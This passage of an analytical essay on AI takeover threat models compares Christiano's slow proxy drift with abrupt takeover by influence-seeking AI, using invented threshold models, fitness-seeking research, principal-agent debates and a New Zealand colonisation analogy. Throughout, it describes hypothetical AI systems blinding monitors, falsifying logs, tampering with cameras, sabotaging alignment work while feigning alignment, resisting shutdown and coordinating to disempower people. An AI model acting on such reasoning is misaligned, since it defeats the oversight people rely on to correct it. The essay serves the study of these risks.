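If the system dislikes both lying and failed rebellions, it needs as much delegation in a crisis as it would need in calm times without those dislikes. Training that gave AI systems even a moderate dislike of either could therefore make a large difference, if developers could rely on it.

Carlsmith argues more broadly that the usual arguments for AI takeover assume a system powerful enough to succeed easily and by many routes. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure, because it would rarely fail, and it could usually find a route that its inhibitions didn't rule out. If takeover is difficult, the details of the system's motives matter much more. This counts against the view that influence-seeking failure needs little delegation, because takeover is most difficult when people have delegated little.

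The example also keeps the value of good behaviour at 0.3, but that value can rise with delegation. Suppose instead that good behaviour is worth d times the gain. Then the system never turns in calm times, because d² is never greater than d. On these assumptions it turns only in a crisis, and a crisis that doubles its chances is enough once d passes 0.5.

Wei Dai suggested that AI systems might gain less from good behaviour, because they may expect people to organise eventually and take back influence from them. Years of patient cooperation would then lead to a smaller role. In that case, serious plans to reduce dependence on AI could give a system a reason to act before people carried them out.

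### Which functions would have to be automated

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Christiano's account of influence-seeking failure was too vague to support firm expectations. In another comment on the essay, he asked whether AI would have to control armies before people could no longer recover, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the systems would have to cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one at a time. Rereading the essay had made him less confident in the scenario.

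In an exchange with Carl Shulman, Christiano counted control of the military as a central example of influence, but he expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity. He thought failure would come soon after it became possible, and that there were easier ways to fail than by losing "a clean war". On this view, AI doesn't need complete military superiority, though Christiano did not say how much less would be enough.

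Christiano's 2023 talk is much more concrete. It describes a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, design robots, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most financial trades. They also do much of law enforcement, run a lot of critical infrastructure and would fight any war. They monitor one another because people can't keep up. Christiano thought that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. When an audience member pressed him about the present, he said that if every system trained with deep learning turned on people at once, "we'd probably be OK".

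That puts the threshold somewhere in the very wide range between the world of February 2023 and one in which AI does nearly everything important. The list also covers a large part of the economy, which seems to undermine the claim that this failure needs less breadth. But Christiano was describing the route to catastrophe he considered most likely, and he said that almost any element could be removed and some risk would remain.

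The items on his list probably don't matter equally. Automated warehouses and trading firms would make AI systems richer, but they wouldn't stop the police from entering a data centre and switching it off. Automated monitoring might stop the police from finding out that they needed to, automated communications might stop them from organising, and automated weapons might keep them out. Monitoring, communications and weapons could be a small share of a country's work.

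It remains unclear whether control of force or control of infrastructure would be enough alone. If people kept the army but AI ran the power grid and the telephone network, soldiers could still walk to the nearest data centre and shut it down, as long as they had food and someone could tell them where to go. If AI ran the army and people kept the grid, people could try to cut off the electricity, but they might have to get past the army to do it. Control of force therefore looks closer to sufficient than control of infrastructure. No one has analysed either case in enough detail to answer Ngo.

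### How much power AI systems would need

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, but doubts that this would necessarily leave people powerless.

One party can gain power without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while the patients become healthier and more able to do what they want. AI systems could similarly gain wealth and technology without leaving people worse off. So the argument for disempowerment needs a further reason why the systems would dominate people or take what they need. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

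One possible reason for AI systems to dominate people is that human labour is useful to them or human resistance threatens them. Bales notes that this works only within a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Systems below the zone are too weak to control people. Systems above it can do everything better themselves and have little to fear, so they have less reason to bother with controlling anyone. (Systems with insatiable goals might still take the land and energy that people live on, whether or not people were useful or dangerous to them.)

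Even within the zone, force has to work better than trade. Countries often buy things they could try to seize from their neighbours, because wars are expensive and may go badly. An AI system that attacked people would face whatever other AI they still controlled, and perhaps some independent systems that had sided with them. Trade also makes good behaviour more valuable. If good behaviour were worth 0.8 instead of 0.3 of the gain in the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 0.55 to 0.89 in calm times and from 0.39 to 0.63 in a crisis.

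Defenders of the influence-seeking view can reasonably reply that the point of no return requires less than Bales's most radical outcomes, in which people lose the means to live decent lives or to shape any part of civilisation. It is reached once people can no longer correct or remove the AI systems, even if the systems still trade with them and treat them tolerably. A system with modest goals might never use its position to do anything worse, but people would then depend on its goals staying modest.

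The other reply is that strong empowerment does not require extreme capability, because people can give AI systems power. According to Bales, the argument for disempowerment relies partly on the claim that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. A country that automates its army and removes the human commanders has empowered an AI system enormously, even if the system is no better at strategy than the officers it replaced.

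This second reply works, but it changes what defenders of the view can claim. If AI systems are not extraordinarily capable, people must hand them a great deal of power before the systems can take control. That power can be concentrated in a few places, so Bales's argument does not show that the handover must be broad, though it does make it harder to believe that a shallow one would be enough.

### The breadth needed to survive a takeover

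AI systems also have to keep running after they take control. They need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips. If people still maintain the power stations and make the chips, a system that causes an economic collapse may soon stop working.

This makes a takeover less attractive as well as harder to sustain. Carlsmith points out that a person might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no interest in ruling it after a nuclear war. An AI system might likewise gain little from controlling a ruined industrial economy. If the damage halved the value of success, the threshold in the simple example would rise from 0.55 to 0.77, or from 0.39 to 0.55 in a crisis.

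A system could avoid the problem by waiting until robots had taken over enough of industry to maintain it. That would require broad delegation, perhaps nearly as broad as slow drift requires. Or the system could take control without causing a collapse and keep people working through wages, threats or deception. People might then still be doing most of society's jobs long after they had lost control of it.

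Those workers would keep some leverage because they could refuse to repair the machines. It would be weaker here than against slow drift, because systems that controlled the police and the telephone network could make a strike hard to organise and dangerous to join. It might still matter, especially if the systems needed skilled engineers whom they could not easily force to do good work.

Influence-seeking failure therefore probably needs less breadth than slow drift, provided the systems can take control without destroying what they run on. But it needs much more authority and criticality in the functions people would use to regain control, above all monitoring, communications and armed force. An AI adviser whose advice ministers usually follow could contribute a good deal to drift, but it could not stop the ministers from switching it off if soldiers and technicians still obeyed them. Keeping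 people in most jobs would protect a country fairly well against permanent drift, but much less against an influence-seeking system that already ran the army.

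## The case that both are stages of one process

Permanent drift seems to need a broad handover, while an influence-seeking failure needs a narrower one with more authority. This comparison treats the two as alternatives, but drift could help to produce influence-seeking systems, or stop people from dealing with them. In that case, it would make little sense to ask which failure needs less delegation, because drift would be contributing to the influence-seeking failure.

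Christiano's essay already suggests that the two failures are stages of one process. Part II begins in the world of Part I, and the essay blurs the distinction between a broken proxy and a system that never pursued the proxy. Once influence-seeking systems are entrenched in that world, he wrote, the result can be "a rapid phase transition" to a much worse one in which humans lose control completely.

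*What failure looks like* compares machine learning to competitive economies and ecosystems, which can also give rise to "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence. Such a pattern might emerge from a whole economy of interacting programs rather than from one AI system, as engineers adjust automated companies and keep the versions that do well. No single program would need a hidden goal, and an outside observer might struggle to tell which of the two failures was happening.

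Later writers separated the two kinds of failure more sharply. Kulveit and colleagues contrast gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeover and cite Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, although half of his essay describes it.

### How long drift could last

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman pressed Christiano on how the slow story ends. Christiano answered that robot armies were an important part of Part II but not a short-term concern in Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that really did avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions predicted to produce videos that people would rate as acceptable. Even after things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, because the problems would involve facts about the situation too complicated for people to understand.

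Shulman pointed out that Christiano had himself described how this kind of training could fail, by producing an AI that tampers with the camera. Christiano expected that to happen late, because most ways of tampering involve earlier stages that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. But he agreed that this defence would eventually fail. An AI takeover would then follow "shortly later in objective time", perhaps on the order of a year.

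He used "objective time" to mean calendar time. He expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of extremely rapid AI-driven technological progress, so a lot could happen in that year. He conceded that Part I was misleading about this. It described the last moments when people could still have changed the outcome, but those moments might be brief. He wrote that if someone has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048.

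Shulman thought intermediate outcomes were generally unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation by social media that maximises clicks. People who had lost the power to reverse such harms would eventually lose almost all control. The only lasting mixture he could imagine was geographical, with AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its AI assistants and robot army.

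Neither of them offered evidence for how long drift would last, and the estimate of a year depends on very fast AI progress. If AI improved slowly over several decades, drift could last that long too, and calling it a stage would be much less informative.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, has since made a more detailed argument for instability. He thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat when AI stays somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. But he argues that this would play out over several years, during which people could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If these AIs were aligned enough to make real progress, each generation would help to align the next.

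If the AIs made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work while pretending to be aligned, as in the power-seeking scenario. Or they might only be chasing their own scores, without trying to stop people from improving the oversight. Davidson thinks people would probably notice in that case. People's attempts to fix the problem might then produce either properly aligned AI or AI that seeks power on a global scale.

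A simple invented model shows the idea. Let a, between 0 and 1, be how well aligned one generation of AI is, and let b be the level it needs in order to make the next generation better than itself. Then

new a = a + 0.5(a − b),

with any result above 1 or below 0 cut off at that limit. If b stays at 0.6, a generation that starts above it leads to full alignment and one that starts below it leads to none. But Davidson also suggests that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex. In the last column, b therefore starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.05 with each generation.

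| Generation | Start at 0.70, b fixed | Start at 0.50, b fixed | Start at 0.68, b rising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

When b rises, alignment improves for four generations and then falls, slowly at first. Partial alignment is unstable here too, but it lasts long enough for people to hand a lot over to AI, and the early improvement would encourage them to. Davidson accepts that the intermediate state might persist.

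### How corrections could produce influence-seeking systems

These arguments are reasons to think that drift might not last, but they don't explain how a system that optimizes a measure could become one that takes control. Christiano gave a possible mechanism in his 2023 talk. He described a world with "very few humans who understand the most important domains", which he said was not inherently bad. Most people today don't know how an Amazon warehouse works but trust that somebody does, whereas in the world he described there may be nobody who understands such things.

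The less people can judge a decision by the reasoning behind it, the more they have to train AI systems by trying decisions and scoring the results. A system trained this way can raise its score by corrupting the measurement. It might flatter the person who grades it, or write code that passes only the tests it expects. A more capable system might falsify logs, or compromise a server so that investigators can't find out what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower humanity, so that nobody can lower their scores afterwards.

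An AI system could pursue the same goal across this whole range, from ordinary proxy failure at the mild end to a takeover at the far end. Christiano didn't expect AI systems to move steadily along the range, because partial attempts at tampering get caught. If a system disables a server and a person gives it a low score, training might teach it either to stop tampering or to prevent anyone from ever marking the tampering as bad. Both would avoid the low score, and he thought it very unclear which one training would produce.

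In the slow story, people hold off the worst by noticing failures and patching them. These patches could also help bring on the abrupt failure. Suppose a survey of crime victims reveals that an AI policing system has been suppressing reports, and its developers train it to do better on the survey. It might start preventing crime, or it might find a way to influence who answers the survey. How often this would happen is an empirical question, and Christiano expected that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear before any catastrophe.

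### Systems that want to score well

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes fitness-seeking, the motive to perform well in training and evaluation. This motive doesn't fit neatly into either of Christiano's stories. The simplest example is a system that wants a high reward on its current task, whatever the task is.

If a police system had learned to care about low reported crime itself, it would keep caring after its developers switched to rewarding fast response times. A fitness-seeking system would switch to response times at once. A fitness-seeking system is also much less ambitious than a scheming AI as usually pictured, whose goal requires control over the world's resources. People can give it a high score using almost no resources. Copies of it may have little reason to help one another, because each wants a reward for its own task. It tends to cheat during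 the task instead of waiting for years, so people will probably notice some of the cheating.

One variety is closer to Christiano's influence-seeking systems. Its goal is for developers to keep choosing it for deployment, so it has a reason to hide anything that might make them withdraw it.

Redwood Research describes four ways fitness-seeking could still end in disempowerment. The earliest is "Potemkin work", which looks good where someone might check it but may be poor elsewhere. Safety research is hard to check, whereas research that makes AI more capable can rely more on experiments and benchmark scores. A laboratory that delegated both to AI might get much more capable AI along with safety plans that are only superficially convincing. This is very close to slow proxy drift, but within a single company.

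Fitness-seeking may also be unstable. One copy of a system might acquire an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an extremely ambitious task. It could then spread the goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. The ambitious goal might replace fitness-seeking because a system that cares about the distant future has a reason to recruit help, which a system trying to score well on today's task usually lacks.

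If a system will do almost anything for a reward, a hostile person or another AI could also offer it one for helping to remove its developers from control.

Finally, a sufficiently capable system might take control just to guarantee its score. Because people are unpredictable, force might be more reliable than their cooperation, even if they would have given the system what it wanted. Its capability and access would have changed by then, but its motive could be the same one that produced the Potemkin work.

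The analysis also includes a version of Christiano's worry about corrections. Training against every cheat developers find may favour systems that can tell which cheats will go unnoticed, and perhaps systems with longer-term and more ambitious goals. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and doubts that systems capable of taking over would still be fitness-seekers. If they were not, one failure could still lead to the other, but the systems' motives would have changed in between.

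### Losing the ability to respond

Drift could also make a takeover easier without itself producing any influence-seeking systems. One of the gradual disempowerment paper's authors, replying to a critic online, said this was a large part of why they were interested in the subject. On this view, drift raises the risk of takeover much as a race between developers does, but more generally. The author admitted that the paper had not worked out the connection in much detail, and said the other authors might not agree.

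Douglas and Cotton-Barratt (2025) describe the general pattern in *Disempowerment spirals*. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's ability to respond to it. For instance, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes it easier to intimidate and corrupt more people.

They divide the ability to respond into three parts: reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination. Slow drift would seem to damage reasoning first, because the reports people rely on keep getting better while things get worse. It could then damage coordination, as people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. An influence-seeking system that controlled the army would attack implementation directly.

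Douglas and Cotton-Barratt also point out that a threat often weakens its victim's defences against other threats. HIV, for example, usually kills people indirectly, by destroying the immune system so that otherwise minor infections can be fatal.

The invented takeover example gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. There, a system turned on people once d² passed 0.3 (d above 0.55), with one d for seizing key functions and the other for blinding their monitors. Suppose drift has already made the monitoring so poor that blinding it works nine times in ten. The condition becomes

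0.9d > 0.3, or d > 0.33.

In a crisis that doubles the chance of success, the threshold falls to 0.17. If people had kept good independent monitoring, so that attempts to blind it succeeded only four times in ten, the threshold in calm times would be 0.75.

But the spiral pattern by itself is weak evidence that Christiano's two stories are one process. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt also find it in cults, burnout and companies that drive away their best staff, which are separate processes. They say they have no tight argument for applying it to most existential risks. The pattern is more useful as a reason to look for the point of no return well before the final collapse, when people still have substantial power but not enough to contain the problem.

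### What would still differ

Each failure could also happen without the other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that drift might continue even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted. And if progress were fast enough, an influence-seeking system could take control from inside a laboratory before the rest of society had drifted far. The two failures are therefore not necessarily stages of one process, though that may be the most likely path.

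Even on that path, the remedies would differ. A survey of crime victims helps people correct a bad proxy but can't make an automated army obey orders, and human commanders who can refuse an unlawful order don't make the crime figures more accurate. Some remedies can even reduce one risk while increasing another. In a list of research projects that followed the gradual disempowerment paper, one of its authors guessed that concentrating all advanced AI development in a single national laboratory would reduce racing, and so the risk of misalignment. It might also make a coup more likely and leave citizens with less power over the state. Independent monitoring looks like the best candidate for addressing both failures, since it keeps proxies correctable and makes a takeover harder.

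The amount of warning would depend on how quickly drift led to a takeover. Davidson suggests that work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins. That is reasonable if drift takes decades, but less so if a takeover comes about a year after people can no longer follow what is happening, since many countries would not hold a national election in that time.

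The two failures would also still become permanent at different levels of delegation. Drift on its own probably becomes permanent only when machines can do nearly everything that matters. A country heading that way would probably automate its monitoring, communications and armed forces before all of its lorry driving and building work. If influence-seeking systems were present, the country would therefore probably reach the threshold for abrupt failure first, especially if drift had already lowered that threshold. If training never produced such systems, the country would keep drifting until people lost the rest of their leverage, but it would have much longer to change course.

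## Whether people could take back what they have handed over

Having time to change course helps a country only if it is still able to do so. Clarke describes five mechanisms that could prevent people from correcting slow drift, and they require very different amounts of delegation to AI.

Competition can start with a single task. Some American police departments use predictive software that is biased against people of colour. A chief who dropped it would have to pay staff to do the work more fairly, reported crime would probably rise, and the chief's career would suffer. Rohin Shah objected that if the software lowers crime and costs, people might keep it even after careful thought. Clarke accepted this but added that each such choice could entrench the software and that later versions might do more harm.

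Regulatory capture needs even less breadth, because a few rich companies can pay for it. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019 while regulators were trying to restrain it.

The situation is ambiguous when people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Those who think things are fine can point to rising figures, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that life could be better. AI could cause this disagreement while doing a small share of society's work, if that share included the work that produces the figures.

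People usually have to hand over more to AI before dependency and deskilling stop them from taking it back. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse. People would probably modify the network or try to discredit the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. With AI, people would also stop learning to do the work. If AI did most medicine and law, a country could save money by closing most of its medical and law schools.

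Finally, AI systems might oppose the correction, because switching them off would lower their scores. How they did so would depend on how general they were. A police system that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who didn't complain, but it wouldn't run a long campaign against complaining. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut the funding for research into a replacement.

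| Mechanism | Delegation it needs | Effect on correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | One useful task, if rivals also automate it | Makes acting alone expensive |
| Regulatory capture | Little, if a few companies profit greatly | Blocks new rules |
| Ambiguity | Control of the measures people rely on | Prevents agreement that anything is wrong |
| Dependency and deskilling | High criticality and low reversibility; breadth too, if it is to cover all of society | Makes stopping dangerous |
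| Opposition | Authority over whatever people would use to take back control | Defeats the attempt |

Clarke relies on dependency and opposition to explain why the loss would be permanent, and Shah agreed that these two matter most. The other three mainly explain why people would wait too long. Climate change shows how long the wait can be. Five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying the European Union, and each electricity company still does better in the short term by burning fossil fuels. But the permanent damage there comes from physics, so the case is weak evidence about whether people could reverse a social arrangement.

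Farming is a better example of a change that people could not reverse. It arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, although researchers dispute part of the evidence. Farming communities could feed more people, so they displaced their neighbours. After some generations they had too many people to feed by foraging, and probably too few hunting skills, to go back. The change became permanent without anyone having to oppose a return to foraging. But it took a very broad change in how people lived, which fits the view that drift becomes permanent only at a late stage.

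### New Zealand

Clarke's closest precedent is the British colonisation of New Zealand, in which Māori lost most of their influence over the country through competition, ambiguity and opposition. The historical record broadly supports this account but also complicates it.

Māori tribes competed to get muskets because a tribe without them was in danger from any tribe that had them. Tribes that bought muskets then needed ammunition and repairs, which meant forming relationships with Europeans who could supply both, according to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum. The arms race lasted until almost every tribe had muskets, around 1830. NZHistory's *Musket Wars* gives an estimate of 20,000 Māori killed between 1818 and the early 1830s.

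The situation was also ambiguous, because trade made many Māori better off. At first the settlers depended on Māori. Te Ara's encyclopedia entry *Early diet* quotes a bishop who observed in 1842 that settlers in Nelson relied completely on the local tribe for food. In Auckland province alone, Māori owners acquired 37 new flour mills between 1846 and 1860.

In 1840 about 540 Māori signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Clarke says they all signed the Māori version, but NZHistory counts 39 who did not. The British believed the treaty gave them sovereignty, but at first it changed little. After 22 settlers died at Wairau in 1843, the governor took no action against the tribe involved, Ngāti Toa. According to NZHistory's *NZ in the 19th century*, he blamed the settlers, and he lacked the soldiers to punish anyone in any case.

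The treaty also made the Crown the only legal buyer of Māori land. Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land* reports that the Crown used this monopoly to buy two thirds of the country. In 1848 it paid £2,000 for 20 million acres in the largest sale by the Ngāi Tahu people, according to Te Ara's *The Ngāi Tahu claim*. Clarke puts that area at over 30% of New Zealand. The Christchurch Art Gallery says the Crown later conceded it had wrongly included the West Coast, which effectively reduced the purchase to about 13.5 million acres, or roughly a fifth of the country. The sellers never saw the plan that showed the boundaries.

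In 1840 New Zealand had about 2,000 settlers and 70,000 to 90,000 Māori. By 1858, according to Te Ara, there were 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. That year several tribes chose a Māori king to stop further land sales and make their own laws, but some chiefs refused to put themselves under another chief's authority. The government treated the movement as a challenge to the Crown, and by 1864 its troops occupied most of Waikato, the king's home region. Māori could get little help from Parliament, because only men with individually held property could vote. Māori held their land in common, so almost none qualified. A reform in 1867 gave them four of the 76 seats.

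The government then confiscated land from tribes it considered rebels. NZHistory gives the total as about 500,000 hectares, but Tupu.nz gives 1.3 million. By 1920 Māori owned around 8% of the country.

The point of no return probably fell between 1843, when the governor couldn't have enforced his will, and 1864. Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939* shows that Māori still controlled most of the North Island's land in the early 1860s. By then the British side already had the purchasing monopoly, a parliament that excluded almost all Māori, and the larger army. Control of a few institutions therefore seems to have mattered more than the share of land that had changed hands.

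New Zealand's history also gives some reason to doubt that economic leverage would protect people from drift for long. The settlers of 1842 needed Māori farmers, but that need faded as the settlers learned to farm the land and more settlers arrived. The united Māori movement against land sales began only in the year the settlers became the majority.

The analogy has serious limits. Te Ara attributes most of the change in Māori numbers in the early 19th century to introduced diseases, and neither of Christiano's stories has an equivalent. The British could also call on troops from an empire. And Māori were dealing with another people who had their own aims from the start, whereas drift needs no rival. Clarke offers New Zealand as a precedent for slow drift, but a partner that cooperates while weak and turns to force once strong looks at least as much like an influence-seeking system.

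The loss was also partly reversible. Since 1975 a tribunal has heard Māori claims against the Crown and helped to settle many of them. But the tribunal came more than a century after the land was taken, and its terms were set by the government that had taken it.

### A test of recoverability

People can recover a function if they can restore it in less time than society can manage without it. Judging this requires estimating both lengths of time.

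Suppose AI plans all of a country's food deliveries, and local shops and depots hold 20 days' worth of food. The system then fails, and the share of normal deliveries that human planners can arrange rises steadily from zero to 100% over T days. They miss half the deliveries during that time, so the country needs T/2 days' worth of stock.

| | Two years after the handover | Ten years after the handover |
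| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to restore deliveries (T) | 30 days | 120 days |
| Stock needed | 15 days' worth | 60 days' worth |
| Stock held | 20 days' worth | 20 days' worth |
| Result | The country recovers | Food runs out on day 22 |

In the second case, the planners are arranging only 18% of normal deliveries when the food runs out. The AI does the same work in both cases, but by the second, the old planners have retired and nobody has trained new ones. Rationing would help, though not enough. If everyone ate 70% of the usual amount, the country could survive a restoration time of about 82 days instead of 40.

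A government could pass this test for each function and still be in trouble if several systems failed at once. Suppose that two years after the handover, AI plans fuel and medicine deliveries as well as food, and the country would rely on the same former planners to repair all three systems. Any one failure would take 30 days to repair. If all three systems failed together and the planners split into equal groups, each repair might take 90 days, and the country would need 45 days' worth of food. This is why Christiano's correlated automation failure is so much worse than the same failures spread over several years.

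The test gives different results for the functions that matter most to each of his two stories. A country could manage without official crime statistics for years, long enough to train new statisticians. Courts and newspapers would be harder to rebuild, but society wouldn't collapse within a week of losing them. People could therefore recover most of the functions that keep drift in check, one at a time, if they decided to, but competition, capture and ambiguity work by preventing that decision.

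Power grids and military communications may allow only hours or days for repair. They could fail the test even if everybody agreed on what to do, and even if very little had been handed over to AI. The test also assumes that nothing interferes with the repair. An influence-seeking system that could keep engineers out of the control room might delay restoration indefinitely.

### A function that is easy to take back

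People could easily take back some functions. For example, if driverless taxis carried a small share of a state's traffic, the state could bar them from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

Most adults in the state can still drive on a freeway, so returning to human drivers would take almost no time. Nothing else stops working when the rides stop. The state doesn't need the taxi company's software to find out what happened or to enforce its order. The company also has good reason to comply if it wants to keep operating on city streets.

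Even so, people might argue about whether the ban made anyone safer, because driverless cars might crash less often than human drivers. If driverless cars carried most commuters and few young people had learned to drive, the same ban might strand a large part of the workforce and cause more crashes, and regulators would be much slower to impose it. A government that can quickly reverse a visible mistake in a less critical function may therefore be unable to do so in the functions that determine whether control is lost permanently.

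### Owners, voters and truthful advice

Davidson doubts that all of humanity would lose the power to correct problems unless AI were seriously misaligned. People who lost their wages could still own shares and land, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

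Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. A few dozen people lead the main governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would hear that they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reasons to coordinate. Ordinary citizens might also have AI systems that represented their political interests. He expects some people to keep a great deal of power while most lose theirs. He guesses that if developers had solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

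Concentration would still prevent most people from taking back what they had handed over. In a hypothetical country of 100 families, wages make up 60% of all income and every family earns the same wage. Ten families own all the capital, which brings in the other 40%, so the remaining ninety receive 54% of the country's income. If AI then does all the work, the ten owners receive 100%. Humans as a group have lost nothing, but ninety families now depend on what they can persuade the owners or the government to give them.

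In an online discussion of Davidson's argument, one of the gradual disempowerment paper's authors replied that people can formally own something without really controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Officials might similarly keep their posts and approve whatever the government's AI systems proposed. If those systems instead served the president personally, the country would be moving toward a dictatorship. Another participant pointed out that British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully, since Parliament's side executed Charles I and James II lost his throne. On that reading, the example is closer to a violent takeover.

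The same author argued that whoever produces culture shapes what people want, so consumers with plenty of money might still spend it on things that weaken them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. He also asked why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the systems' goals.

A second author thought leaders might notice and go ahead anyway, accepting a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI took over and did as it pleased. Each leader who took such a deal would gain a short-term advantage, which would put pressure on the others to take one too.

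Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies across several rival blocs, with customers who preferred AI that flattered them. Companies would gradually stop offering systems that told people how much control they were losing, because those systems made the companies look bad. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought it unlikely on the scale required.

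The disagreement depends largely on whether the advice would be truthful. If it were, a few dozen powerful people could probably stop the drift in time. But in Christiano's slow story, training rewards AI advisers for reassuring people, so a leader who relied on one would learn of the problem late or not at all. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest when alignment is already good, which is also when drift is least dangerous.

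### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual loss of control leave out social conflict, and that they include plenty of feedback that worsens the loss but hardly any that counteracts it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than those workers were.

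People also act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a society that believed AI was about to take control might restrict it early enough to prevent that. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social behaviour caused by people anticipating a technological break. He also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. For example, a country that had kept its human planners could lend some to a neighbour whose food deliveries had failed.

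Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution, but in Jedlička's reading they assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold it off. For that to happen, governments would have to have handed AI a lot of authority over the police and the army. Until then, protesters would still face human officers, who might refuse to act against them.

His historical cases are better evidence that people would resist than that they would regain control. He accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also writes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people whose livelihoods depended on AI might form a bloc to defend it. The Māori king's movement is also a warning, because it organised resistance after the balance of power had shifted. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth slide into permanent disempowerment less plausible, but he does not work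 out when resistance would succeed and gives little reason to think it would.

### Whether abler agents are worse agents

Soon after Christiano's essay appeared, the economist Robin Hanson objected to it in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). When someone (the principal) hires a helper (the agent), the agent may know things the principal can't see, and may be able to use them to take more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson thought it plausible that if AI did twice as much for people, they would gain about twice as much and lose about twice as much to agency problems, and so would still come out ahead.

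Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agents and the people they serve to suggest that smarter agents leave those people worse off. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and they typically find that agents earn modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler advisers, and Hanson suspected the opposite.

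*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, examines this objection. When they asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, he said it didn't. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and the harm would come later, when people had a smaller share of influence or came into conflict with them. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

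An invented example shows how both men could be right. Suppose the world's wealth grows by 20% a year, and AI systems keep a fifth of the gains on whatever people own and reinvest it at the same rate. Human wealth then grows by 16% a year. After twenty years people are about 19 times richer but own only about half of the world's wealth, even though no single contract has gone badly wrong. The example assumes that AI systems keep what they earn, whereas Hanson thought that most of the wealth AI generated could go to its owners.

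Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the existing models apply to AI. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and that courts will enforce the contract. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told them that one could easily write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a catastrophe. The result would follow so directly from the assumptions that economists have had little reason to study it. Hanson replied that people can complain about limited and fragile models in any field, and that he had only asked those who think AI is radically different to argue for that view.

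Hanson's request is fair for slow drift, where the harm is supposed to come from delegated work that people can partly monitor. It has less force against influence-seeking failure. A bodyguard may draw an ordinary salary for years and then kill the king, and nobody could predict the killing from the salary. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the history of rulers killed by their own guards may be a closer guide to many AI risks than the usual economic models. The child monarch is safer with an able regent if other adults can judge the regent's work and remove him. That protection weakens if the regent's colleagues take his side, and Hanson lists easy coordination between agents as one of the things that make delegation harder.

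## Whether influence-seeking systems would act together

In the earlier takeover example, one system chose whether to turn on people. A real country would probably hand its power grid, army and tax office to different AI systems, and perhaps none of them could take control alone. If so, an abrupt failure could happen only after people had handed much more to one system, or if several systems turned on people at about the same time.

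### Why powerful systems might police one another

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo doubted that influence-seeking systems would act together. He expected the most influential systems to monitor one another and strengthen safeguards against catastrophe, because they would have the most to lose from it.

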